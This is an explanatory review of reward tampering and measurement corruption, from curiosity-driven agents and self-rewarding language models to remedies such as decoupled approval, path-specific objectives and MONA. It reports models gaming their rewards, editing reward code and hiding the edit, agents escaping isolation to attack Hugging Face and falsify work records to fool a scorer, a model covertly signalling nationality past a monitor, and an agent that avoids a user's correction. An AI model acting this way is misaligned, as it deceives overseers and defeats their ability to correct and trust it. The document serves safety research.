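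Krueger, Maharaj and Leike separate these two possibilities in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift means that a learning algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. A curious agent does this constantly. An incentive for such shift exists only if the training process favours the algorithm for causing it. They call the incentive hidden when it is present but the algorithm does not pursue it, and show that changing the algorithm can lead it to do so.

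The policy can learn to steer its encoder only if training connects an action with rewards that arrive after the encoder has changed. Existing designs make that connection weak. On DM-HARD-8, BYOL-Explore learns from sequences of 80 steps and scores each whole sequence with the same version of the world model, so an action cannot increase the later rewards in its own sequence by altering the encoder. Rewards beyond the sequence count only through an estimate of how much reward usually follows from the agent's situation. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate still has a weight of about 0.45 after 80 steps, but the agent's situation contains little information about how its past data changed the encoder.

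Any benefit from changing the encoder would also be shared among workers. Pathak and colleagues trained each agent with twenty workers playing in parallel. If one worker's data changed the encoder in a way that raised rewards, all twenty would receive more, whether or not they had taken the action responsible, so training would have little basis for crediting that action.

An outer layer of selection could supply the missing connection. Krueger and colleagues found that meta-learning, in which a second process selects or adjusts the learners, can lead a system to exploit its influence over its own inputs even when the inner learner optimizes only for immediate results. They also found that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes has the same effect without an outer process.

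Suppose a designer ran a hundred curious agents and kept those that had collected the most curiosity reward. These might be good explorers, but they might also be agents whose habits keep a noisy television represented in their encoders' features. Agents with collapsed encoders would earn nothing and be discarded. Selecting by the game's score, which is how Guo and colleagues measure performance, would not favour inflated curiosity reward in this way.

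If a policy did learn to steer its encoder, it would steer it away from collapse. Its reward depends on prediction errors, and an encoder that preserves unpredictable detail produces more of them. This would also be a form of corruption, but the opposite of collapse.

### What survives under each definition

Collapse can be reward function tampering even though it lowers the reward, because tampering requires only that the agent influence the reward function by breaking a condition the designers relied on. Collapse qualifies if the agent is the whole learning system, including the training process, and the designers relied on the features staying informative. Pathak and colleagues evidently did rely on this, since they checked for degenerate solutions. Collapse does not qualify if the agent is only the policy, because the policy did not cause it.

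The formal version of the definition is stricter. Everitt and colleagues represent the designers' conditions as a set of permitted combinations of states and actions. A training update is neither a state nor an action, so it cannot break such a condition unless we redescribe it as an action. The model does allow the agent's actions to influence the reward parameters, and the policy's choice of data counts as such an influence. This makes the television a possible case of feedback tampering. The designers expected the features to leave out noise, which works only as long as the noise is unrelated to the agent's actions, and the agent breaks that condition by changing channels. This can count as tampering even if training did not reward the agent for changing channels, because the definition does not require an incentive.

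If we treat the encoder and its training as the agent, collapse is closer to gaming. The agent's score is the prediction loss, and nobody has altered its formula. The agent gets a perfect score through features that the formula permits, much as the robot in the earlier example drove in circles. If we instead treat the policy as the agent, the same collapse is a corrupted reward function. Collapse would count as input tampering only if we treated the encoder as a sensor. It would then resemble a covered lens, although the policy would still not have covered it.

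Measurement tampering requires several measurements that all show a success that did not happen. A collapsed encoder produces one, because a prediction loss near zero looks like an excellent model of the world to a researcher watching it during training. But the Intrinsic Curiosity Module also has a loss that measures how well it can recover the agent's actions, and a complete collapse would normally raise that loss. Nothing in the training would falsify this second measurement to match the first. An encoder trained on the prediction error alone has only one measurement, so it does not meet the requirement either.

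## Do language models corrupt the measurements that score them?

When a curious agent's encoder collapses, the policy loses reward. Researchers have also trained language models on rewards computed from the models' own outputs, which makes one network both the policy and most of the instrument that scores it. If training corrupts that instrument, the policy's reward can increase.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

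Reinforcement learning on maths problems normally needs an answer key. In 2025 two groups replaced the key with something the model produces itself.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the probabilities are all about equal, the model has no idea what comes next, and if a few tokens have nearly all the probability, it is confident. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from equal, averaged over the n tokens of a response:

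self-certainty = (1/n) · Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

Here U gives every token the same probability, and pᵢ is the model's predicted distribution for token i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The model writes seven responses to each problem, and training makes the more confident ones more likely. This should help if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

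In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The model answers each problem 32 times, and each response earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. This should help if the answers a model gives most consistently are usually correct.

Both methods are meant to reward correctness, but they measure confidence or agreement. At first, these track correctness quite well. A model with 3 billion parameters, rewarded only for self-certainty, improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a standard set of 500 maths problems, compared with 63.6% for the same training with an answer key. At its best, the model trained on agreement roughly doubled its initial average accuracy on three other tests.

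But the agreement reward has the same weakness as an unprotected prediction error. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving an identical response to every problem, since it then always agrees with itself. This corresponds to an encoder that outputs constant features. A model that always solves every problem correctly earns the same reward, so training will tend towards whichever behaviour is easier to reach.

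### From early gains to collapse

On a set of 17,398 competition problems, the model trained on agreement reached its best accuracy after about 400 to 600 training steps. Its accuracy then dropped substantially as its reward suddenly rose. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found almost random strings of tokens, followed by the same final answer for nearly every problem.

Other rewards of this kind have had similar results. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model on five of them, and each time accuracy rose and then fell. They tuned the settings separately for each reward, but accuracy eventually declined with nearly all settings. When they combined the most stable choices, collapse still occurred after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

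The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What can raise it without better answers | Failure that He and colleagues observed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | More confidence in each token | Gradual decline |
| Agreement with the majority | Giving the same answer every time | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Writing fewer tokens | Very short answers |
| Low entropy (two versions) | Repeating tokens that are easy to predict | Repetitive text |

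The third reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred such tokens give less than 0.00003, so shortening a response raises the reward far more than making it correct.

He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening, which means that training strengthens whatever the model already preferred. Let p be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer. If one round of training ran to its optimum with that answer as the key, the new probability would be

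p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous version. With β = 1, chosen here for illustration, a majority of 40% grows to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. (Real training moves only part of the way in each round.) The correct answer does not appear in the formula. If the same answer stays in the lead, its probability converges to 1, so the first vote decides the outcome.

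The model was also trained on 25 problems, one at a time, using one of the low-entropy rewards. In 22 cases it only became more confident in the answer it initially favoured, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

For some problems, then, the instrument was already wrong before training began. On these problems, training removed the disagreement between responses, which had been a sign of the model's uncertainty. Across all the problems, though, the link between reading and correctness weakened. He and colleagues tracked how often the agreement reward matched the reward that an answer key would have given, and this share fell while the agreement reward kept rising.

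It is less clear how long self-certainty keeps working as a training reward. Zhao and colleagues found that it stayed near its peak over two passes through their 7,500 problems, but at 128 problems per update, that is only about 117 updates. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training on self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps, even with the one model that remained stable when trained on agreement. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that in runs on two other models, self-certainty rose while accuracy on maths problems fell to zero. Step counts are only roughly comparable across studies because batch sizes differ, but these results suggest that the early stability does not last.

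Response length can drift in either direction. Zhao and colleagues' models mostly wrote longer responses than models trained with an answer key. On programming tasks, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that responses shrank under confidence-based rewards, from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while a comparison model still wrote about 5,300. Self-certainty rose by 29% to 52%, but the models did not get better at solving the problems.

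### A frozen scorer and a frozen answer key

Zhao and colleagues normally use self-certainty only as a number, as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module does with its reward. They also tried raising self-certainty directly by gradient descent. Accuracy improved for a while, and then the model collapsed. This is the simplest form of the gradient route and the closest parallel to encoder collapse among language models, although, unlike in encoder collapse, the policy's score went up.

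Using the reward only as a number gives less protection in a language model scored on its own confidence than in a curious agent with separate networks, because every update to the language model's policy also changes the weights that compute its next score. Making a confident response more likely puts more probability on its tokens, which by itself tends to make the model more confident.

Still, training does not exactly select for this general rise in confidence. Zhao and colleagues subtract the average score of the seven responses from each score and divide by their standard deviation, so the training signal would not change if all seven scores rose by the same amount. Training reinforces only the responses that score above the average, and the overall rise is at least partly a by-product. The third premise, that the system makes the adjustment because it improves the score, is therefore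 clearly true when training raises self-certainty directly, but only partly true of the usual method.

Zhao and colleagues found that using a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, an obvious precaution, made matters worse. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer, which inflated the frozen copy's score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed, while the version whose scorer changed along with the policy remained stable.

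Shafayat and colleagues, however, found that freezing the majority answers made training much more stable. Before training, they stored the original model's majority answer to each problem, and then trained on those answers. Accuracy was comparable to that of the ordinary method.

The two results are consistent because the groups froze different things. Freezing a scorer prevents gradients from changing it, but the policy can still influence the score through its actions, since the text it writes is the scorer's input. The stored answers do not depend on anything the policy does later. Many of them may be wrong, but a policy that gives the same answer to every problem will rarely match them. Similarly, in curiosity research, a switchable television slowed down agents with a frozen encoder because they could still choose the encoder's input.

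A scorer that changes with the policy prevented this trick, but in the longer runs it did not seem to stop the slower decline. Some designs are a compromise between a fixed scorer and one that changes with the policy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one that uses a slowly updated teacher, similar to the second encoder in BYOL-Explore.

These experiments give no evidence that the models represented the instrument that scored them. Trial and error could have led them to append an easy problem, even though doing so looks like a deliberate trick. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a larger model, before any training, would often finish a problem and then start an unrelated one. If the smaller model already did this sometimes, the reward only had to make the behavior more frequent.

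### Models that grade themselves

A model can also state its own score in words. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied what happens when that score is the reward. Wireheading is their term for manipulating the measurement process instead of doing the task. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on one-sentence news summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

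- **Control:** the model only does the task, and an external measure of quality is its reward.
- **Honest:** the model also gives itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the reward is still the external measure.
- **Selfgrade:** the model gives itself a grade, and the grade is the reward.

On summaries, the Llama model in the selfgrade condition soon earned rewards of about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05. In the control condition both were about 0.20.

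Africa and Ting measure inflation by subtracting the average external score from the average grade. Inflation on summaries was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest one. Both conditions use the same grading prompt, so the difference of 0.37 comes from rewarding the grade. The other 0.55 appeared without that reward, and Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence. Some of it may also come from the external measure, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference text and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the honest condition was around zero or negative.

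A model with high grades may still be doing the task, and only the external score can show whether it is. The Llama model mostly stopped doing the task, and its external score on summaries stayed low while its grades rose. The Mistral model also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but it still got about 75% of the answers right.

Africa and Ting's theoretical argument does not quite predict this second result. They assume that manipulation always earns the maximum reward of 1 and that honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Manipulation then earns at least 1 − r more than honest work in every state, so an optimal policy always manipulates. In their experiment, however, each action consists of an answer and a grade, and a grade of 1 earns the full reward whether the answer is good or bad. With that grade, the reward favours neither good answers nor bad ones, so what happens to the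 answers depends on side effects of training.

The model influences the grade through the action route, since it writes the grade, although training also adjusts the weights that produce it. Africa and Ting did not test whether the models represented the link between grade and reward. The result does not require such a representation, because any tendency to write higher numbers increases the reward.

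Whether the models corrupted the measurement here depends on where someone draws the boundary of the instrument, as with the parameter squares in the grid of rocks and diamonds. One could argue that the models gamed an intact reward, since the designers chose to reward high numbers and got them. Africa and Ting see it as tampering, on the view that the designers relied on the grade to follow the quality of the answer.

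### The oracle in NetHack

An agent can also corrupt the input to a reward it cannot set. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, Llama 2, to help train agents for NetHack, a game set in a large dungeon. Llama 2 compared pairs of messages from the game and chose the more promising one in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences and left it unchanged while a separate agent learned to play. The language model supplied part of the reward but never acted in the game.

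In one task the agent receives a reward of 50 for standing near a character called the oracle, who lives several levels down. Agents trained only on that reward never found the oracle, and neither did agents trained only on the language model's preferences. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards found the oracle about 30% of the time.

In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro reports that the successful agents stayed near the surface and never went to the oracle's level. When a monster called a yellow mold appeared, they killed it and ate it. Eating it causes hallucinations, which make every monster look like another randomly chosen character. The agents then stood beside a monster until it happened to look like the oracle. The task's reward function counted this as success because it checks only whether the oracle's symbol is next to the agent's.

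A reader of D'Oro's post doubted the explanation because, with about 385 kinds of monster, the agent would need around 137 turns beside a dangerous creature for a 30% chance of seeing the oracle. One of the two lead researchers looked again and replied that the agent avoids this by pressing Enter, which changes the hallucination without letting time pass in the game, so the monster never attacks.

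The NetHack case fits the definition of input tampering better than the television does. The reward function reads symbols on the screen, and its designers relied on the oracle's symbol to indicate the oracle. Hallucination breaks that connection, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the function cannot detect this. The television, by contrast, appears in the agent's view as what it is. There is a case for calling the NetHack behavior gaming, because eating monsters and hallucinating are ordinary parts of the game and the reward function worked as written. It could still count as gaming if the designers had meant to allow hallucinations, but evidently they had not thought of them.

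The influence came entirely through the action route. There is no sign that the agent represented the reward function, and the language model did not suggest the plan. The agent apparently found it by chance during reinforcement learning, once the language model's preferences had made it good enough to survive for thousands of steps. The behaviour was also fragile, since slightly rewording the instructions to the language model produced an agent that went down the levels to look for the oracle.

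### Editing the reward in a staged test

Trial and error is enough to explain what the models did in the cases so far. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment in which the model had a chance to understand the instrument that scored it. The AI company Anthropic trained a language model in a series of environments that each rewarded a more serious form of cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. In the last, it had access to a copy of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward.

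The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also changed a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful, and not on the series of environments, never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials.

Anthropic never trained the model in the last environment, so training never reinforced editing the reward. The tampering must have carried over from the milder cheating that training did reinforce. In this respect the experiment is the reverse of encoder collapse, where training selects the corruption directly but nothing in the system represents the instrument. The model in the experiment could read the reward code, had information that it was in training, and had a private scratchpad for planning. Anthropic thinks a model needs such awareness to consider tampering at all.

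When Anthropic trained the model to stop flattering users, the rate of tampering fell substantially but not to zero. Standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

The setting was artificial because Anthropic had deliberately rewarded dishonesty and told the model about its situation, and Anthropic drew no conclusions about the models people were using at the time. Evidence from less artificial settings has accumulated since. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This count doesn't show how often such incidents occur, and many of them may have had nothing to do with a score.

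### Agents that investigated their scorer

The largest of these incidents was in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside investigators, who published their findings in August.

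Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. In Africa and Ting's terms, honest work on such a task could earn nothing, so manipulation had the largest possible advantage. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), these agents shared the aim of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked and less at stealing the answers.

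The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They did not use it because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. Much of their joint effort went into getting past this second check. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified parts of what it had done, always on a small scale.

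As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the second check. The agents had an explicit picture of how they were scored, but it was partly wrong. They planned to make two measurements both indicate a success that had not happened, which is very close to measurement tampering as Roger and colleagues define it. But only one of the measurements existed, so falsifying the records could not have changed any score and could only mislead people who read them later.

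The agents exerted all of this influence through their actions. The runs were evaluations, so presumably no training update rewarded what the agents did, and their readiness to influence the scorer must have come from earlier training. Wijk and colleagues did not examine earlier incidents during training, which were outside their remit. The pursuit of individual scores does not fully explain the agents' behavior, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

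The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have caught it. The finding about what the attacking agents believed about the scorer is probably firmer than the one about their motive, because the agents discussed those beliefs in their messages and built their plans around them. The motive is an interpretation, and the investigators say only what it seemed to be.

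## Which of the fixes carry over to an agent that can act on its instrument?

The fixes for encoder collapse limit how training updates can change the features. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to influence their scorer through actions, and the NetHack agents raised their reward through actions too. A fix carries over only if it or a counterpart also works against actions.

Suppose an agent has ten steps. If it works honestly, the instrument reads 1 at each step, for a total reward of 10. If it spends the first two steps altering the instrument, it gets no reward for those steps, but the instrument then reads 5 at each of the remaining eight, for a total of 40. Ordinary reinforcement learning will therefore favour tampering once the agent has discovered it.

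Stop-gradients restrict only training updates, so they don't change these totals. This agent changes the instrument by acting on it, and training receives the reading only as a number, so there is no gradient through the instrument to stop.

The fixes rest on a more general idea, though, which is to leave one of the ways the score could change out of the training update. For an encoder, the designer does this by blocking a path through the code that computes the loss. If an agent can tamper with its instrument, the path to block runs through the world, from the action to the instrument to the reward. That path is harder to block because the designer can read the code but has to estimate what an action does to the world.

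### Judging future steps by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy they call current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At step k, an ordinary agent tries to maximise the sum of its later rewards, each computed with whatever reward function is in place at the time:

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

A current-RF agent instead maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at a later step t, Θₜ are the reward function's parameters at that step, and Θₖ are its parameters at the moment of choice. The agent predicts the states that a plan would lead to and scores all of them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward.

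In the ten-step example, the unaltered instrument would give at most 1 for each of the last eight steps, and only if the agent went back to work. Tampering is therefore worth at most 8, compared with 10 for honest work. The agent cannot raise the value of tampering by altering the present parameters, because they were already in place when it chose its action.

But reward functions also change for good reasons, such as when a user notices that the program rewards rocks instead of diamonds and corrects it. A current-RF agent then switches objectives, and it may clear away rocks that it has just carried to the goal. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. How the agent treats a correction depends on whether it accounts for time-inconsistency when it plans.

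Suppose an agent has ten steps, and its current function assigns 1 to each step spent gathering rocks. A user will correct the function after two steps unless the agent spends one step avoiding the user, and the old function assigns 0 to anything the agent does after the correction. An agent that anticipates the correction expects 2 if it accepts it and 9 if it avoids the user, so it avoids the user. An agent that plans as if it would keep its current function for all ten steps expects 10 if it only gathers rocks and 9 if it also avoids the user, so it only gathers rocks and the user corrects the function.

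Everitt and colleagues get the same contrast in their grid. The agent that anticipates its own change of objective, which they call TI-considering, leaves the parameter squares alone, but it also avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent leaves the parameters alone too, but it doesn't avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds as the designers intended. They don't conclude that every agent should ignore time-inconsistency, because an agent that protects its reward function may be preferable if accidental damage to the function is a bigger worry than a missed correction.

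The TI-ignoring agent closely resembles an encoder trained with a stop-gradient. Each encoder update treats the target as fixed, although the target will change right afterwards. Each of the agent's decisions likewise treats the reward function as fixed, although someone may change it before the next decision.

The guarantee for TI-ignoring agents has two conditions. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could inspect the function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the reward must depend on the state of the world and not on the future parameters, because a function that rewarded certain parameters would give the agent a reason to install them.

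This remedy suits curiosity badly, because designers want a curiosity reward to change. Suppose the first visit to a corridor gives a reward of 1, and each later visit gives half as much as the one before. Ten visits give a total of just under 2, but an agent that scores all ten with its present predictor expects 10. It would plan to keep walking the same corridor, although it would revise the plan as the predictor learned. The problem should be small when the instrument changes little over the period the agent plans for. BYOL-Explore already scores each sequence of experience with a single version of its world model, which has a similar effect.

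### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Current-RF optimisation needs a reward function that the agent can apply to predicted states. Sometimes the only feedback comes from a person or device as events unfold, and the agent can influence that person or device. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for this situation.

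Their feedback is approval, a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise immediate approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training uses only that rating.

Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any feedback given at that step. If the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and chooses each action half the time, a query about working gets 1 plus an average corruption of 5, for a total of 6. A query about tampering gets 0 plus the same 5. Working stays ahead by 1, as it would without tampering, so training favours it.

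For policy gradient methods, the argument takes one line of algebra. The update for a query k is the feedback multiplied by ∇log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely under the policy π. With a true approval of δ(k) and a corruption of c, the average update is

E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The agent draws the query independently of the action that causes the corruption, so the corruption separates into its own factor. The last factor is always zero because the query probabilities add up to 1 under any policy. On average, the agent therefore learns what it would have learned from uncorrupted feedback.

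This works only if the corruption adds the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p. Those queries then receive 10p on average, while queries about working receive 1. Tampering scores higher whenever p is above 0.1, so an agent that starts at 0.5 will learn to tamper, while one that starts below 0.1 will learn to stop. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that some guarantee may still hold if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough.

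They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the feedback itself is a physical object. Two blocks store each value as the distance between them, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then opens a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues count an episode as tampering if the true and the observed feedback ever differ by more than 10. The results for ordinary training and for the policy gradient versions of approval were:

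| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot influence | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval did equally well. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval of the action taken, which the agent maximises one step at a time. Without decoupling, this reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. Those agents tampered when a block lay on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for one. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

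The supervisor in these experiments was unusually accurate about the task because Uesato and colleagues computed its approval with a network trained on the true rewards, though the network was not designed to recognise tampering. A human supervisor would have to rate actions that the agent never carried out, which is harder than rating what it did. The figures also come from only three training runs for ordinary reinforcement learning and two for each of the other methods.

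### Removing a causal path from the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats current-RF optimisation and decoupled approval as special cases of one approach. The designer first marks part of the world as delicate, meaning that a reward for it is hard to define and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, and the program that computes the reward can be another. Training then scores each action by the reward that would follow if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, so effects that pass through the delicate part don't count.

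They illustrate this with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. When the person's position is marked as delicate, training scores every plan as if the person stayed where they are. Pushing therefore gains nothing, and the agent takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to the delicate state even though it has no reason to change it.

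In the ten-step example, the designer would mark the instrument as delicate and make honest work the default. Tampering is then worth at most 8 again, because the instrument would have stayed intact under the default. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they fill in the delicate part:

- Current-RF optimisation holds it at its present value.
- Decoupled approval draws a second action from the agent's own policy and uses that as the default.
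- A designer can also simulate a trusted policy, or write down a rule for how the delicate part normally changes.

A simulated default would suit curiosity better than a fixed reward function, because the predictor could keep learning in the simulation as it would during ordinary exploration. But the designer would need a good simulation. A path-specific objective requires the same intermediate events to affect the reward as if the agent had acted, and to affect the delicate part as if it had not. So no experiment can measure the objective without further assumptions, except for effects over a single step.

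Even with a perfect simulation, the method removes only the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part, so the agent may still influence it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate part stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they note that earlier methods relied on stability without saying so.

Their experiment used a simulation by Krueger and colleagues in which neural networks recommend articles to ten types of user, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Marking the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences and left the recommendations about as accurate. But the drift didn't stop, and some of it occurred even with random recommendations.

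An encoder may not be stable in this sense either. A path-specific objective would remove any incentive to steer an encoder that trains on inverse dynamics. But in the maze with the television, the agent would still change the channel for the immediate surprise, and the features would still contain the noise.

### Counting only the next step

In the ten-step example, tampering earns no reward for the first two steps. An agent that counts only its next reward won't tamper, because a step of honest work earns 1. An agent that looks three steps ahead will, because tampering earns 5 over three steps and honest work earns 3.

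An agent this short-sighted would normally be useless for long tasks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, supplies the missing foresight through the reward. An overseer rates how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, and training maximises the immediate reward plus this rating, one step at a time. The overseer must base the rating on a forecast, without waiting to see what the action leads to.

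An agent trained in this way provably has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not any later ones. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but it has no incentive to prepare a deception that would only help it later.

In one of their tests, a language model builds part of its own instrument. It writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes code that should pass them. A second model checks that the test cases are correct, but not that they cover the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases, many with the same expected answer. Its code passed them easily and earned a high reward, but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

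The two methods used the same rewards. Ordinary training also gave the model credit in the first step for the reward of the second, and this made trivial test cases worthwhile. MONA removed that credit. (To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so the starting point was somewhat artificial.)

A gridworld called Camera Dropbox comes closer to the ten-step example. An agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with one of the two boxes, it can push both into the hole and earn the reward twice. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera, while the fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box as intended.

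MONA doesn't help when an agent can corrupt its score in a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. MONA also doesn't remove a tendency a model already has from earlier training, and the Hugging Face agents apparently had one.

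The method also rules out good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, for which they think better monitoring is usually the first thing to try.

### Evaluators that never change

A frozen encoder corresponds to a reward model that designers train once and then leave alone. If the agent cannot edit the model's file, it cannot change how the model scores a given input. Freezing the model closes the gradient route and the part of the action route that runs through the model's training data.

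The agent still influences the input, as one language model did when it added an easy problem to its answer for a frozen scorer. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a test with loan applications. A language model rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A frozen monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

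After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor flagged almost nothing. The model had learned to signal nationality through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's with more doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed too.

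The experiment shows that a fixed monitor can miss a signal, but it doesn't show that optimisation against the monitor produced the signal. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used the hidden signal. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

A variation on the same task gives clearer evidence. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and used the outcome as approval, in place of an overseer's forecast. In this version, the agent trained with MONA also learned to signal nationality, because the frozen model responded to the tone by making the rewarded decision. Freezing the model did not stop the agent from adapting to it.

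Reward models have a related weakness. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, cites work by Gao and colleagues on policies trained against a learned reward model. The policies' performance by a more reliable standard rose at first, then fell as they increasingly exploited the reward model's errors.

Current-RF optimisation also doesn't stop an agent from faking its inputs. Suppose the agent in the ten-step example spends its first two steps placing a picture in front of a camera, and the intact reward function gives 5 at each step for the picture. The plan is still worth 40 when the present function judges the last eight steps, because that same function gives the picture its reward of 5.

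Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. A reward function could depend on everything the agent has done and seen, so that it can detect when the agent has fixed a picture to its lens. In their grid, such a function could reward the agent only for taking one step up and one to the right and then stopping. This would prevent tampering, but the designer might as well program the route directly. A useful function would have to detect success on many routes.

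Alternatively, the designer can compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest view. An agent that has covered its view with fake diamonds may still have a good record of where the real ones are, since it saw them earlier and could remove the fakes. A reward based on that record would not rise when the agent adds a fake.

The encoder problem recurs here because an agent's beliefs are features that a learned model produces. One version of the model might represent 90% confidence in some state as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Everitt and colleagues propose treating the current model as fixed during planning, as with the reward function. They also assume that the model is trained to predict real observations,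 which favours keeping information about the world. This training does not favour representing progress on the task if no future observation could reveal that progress.

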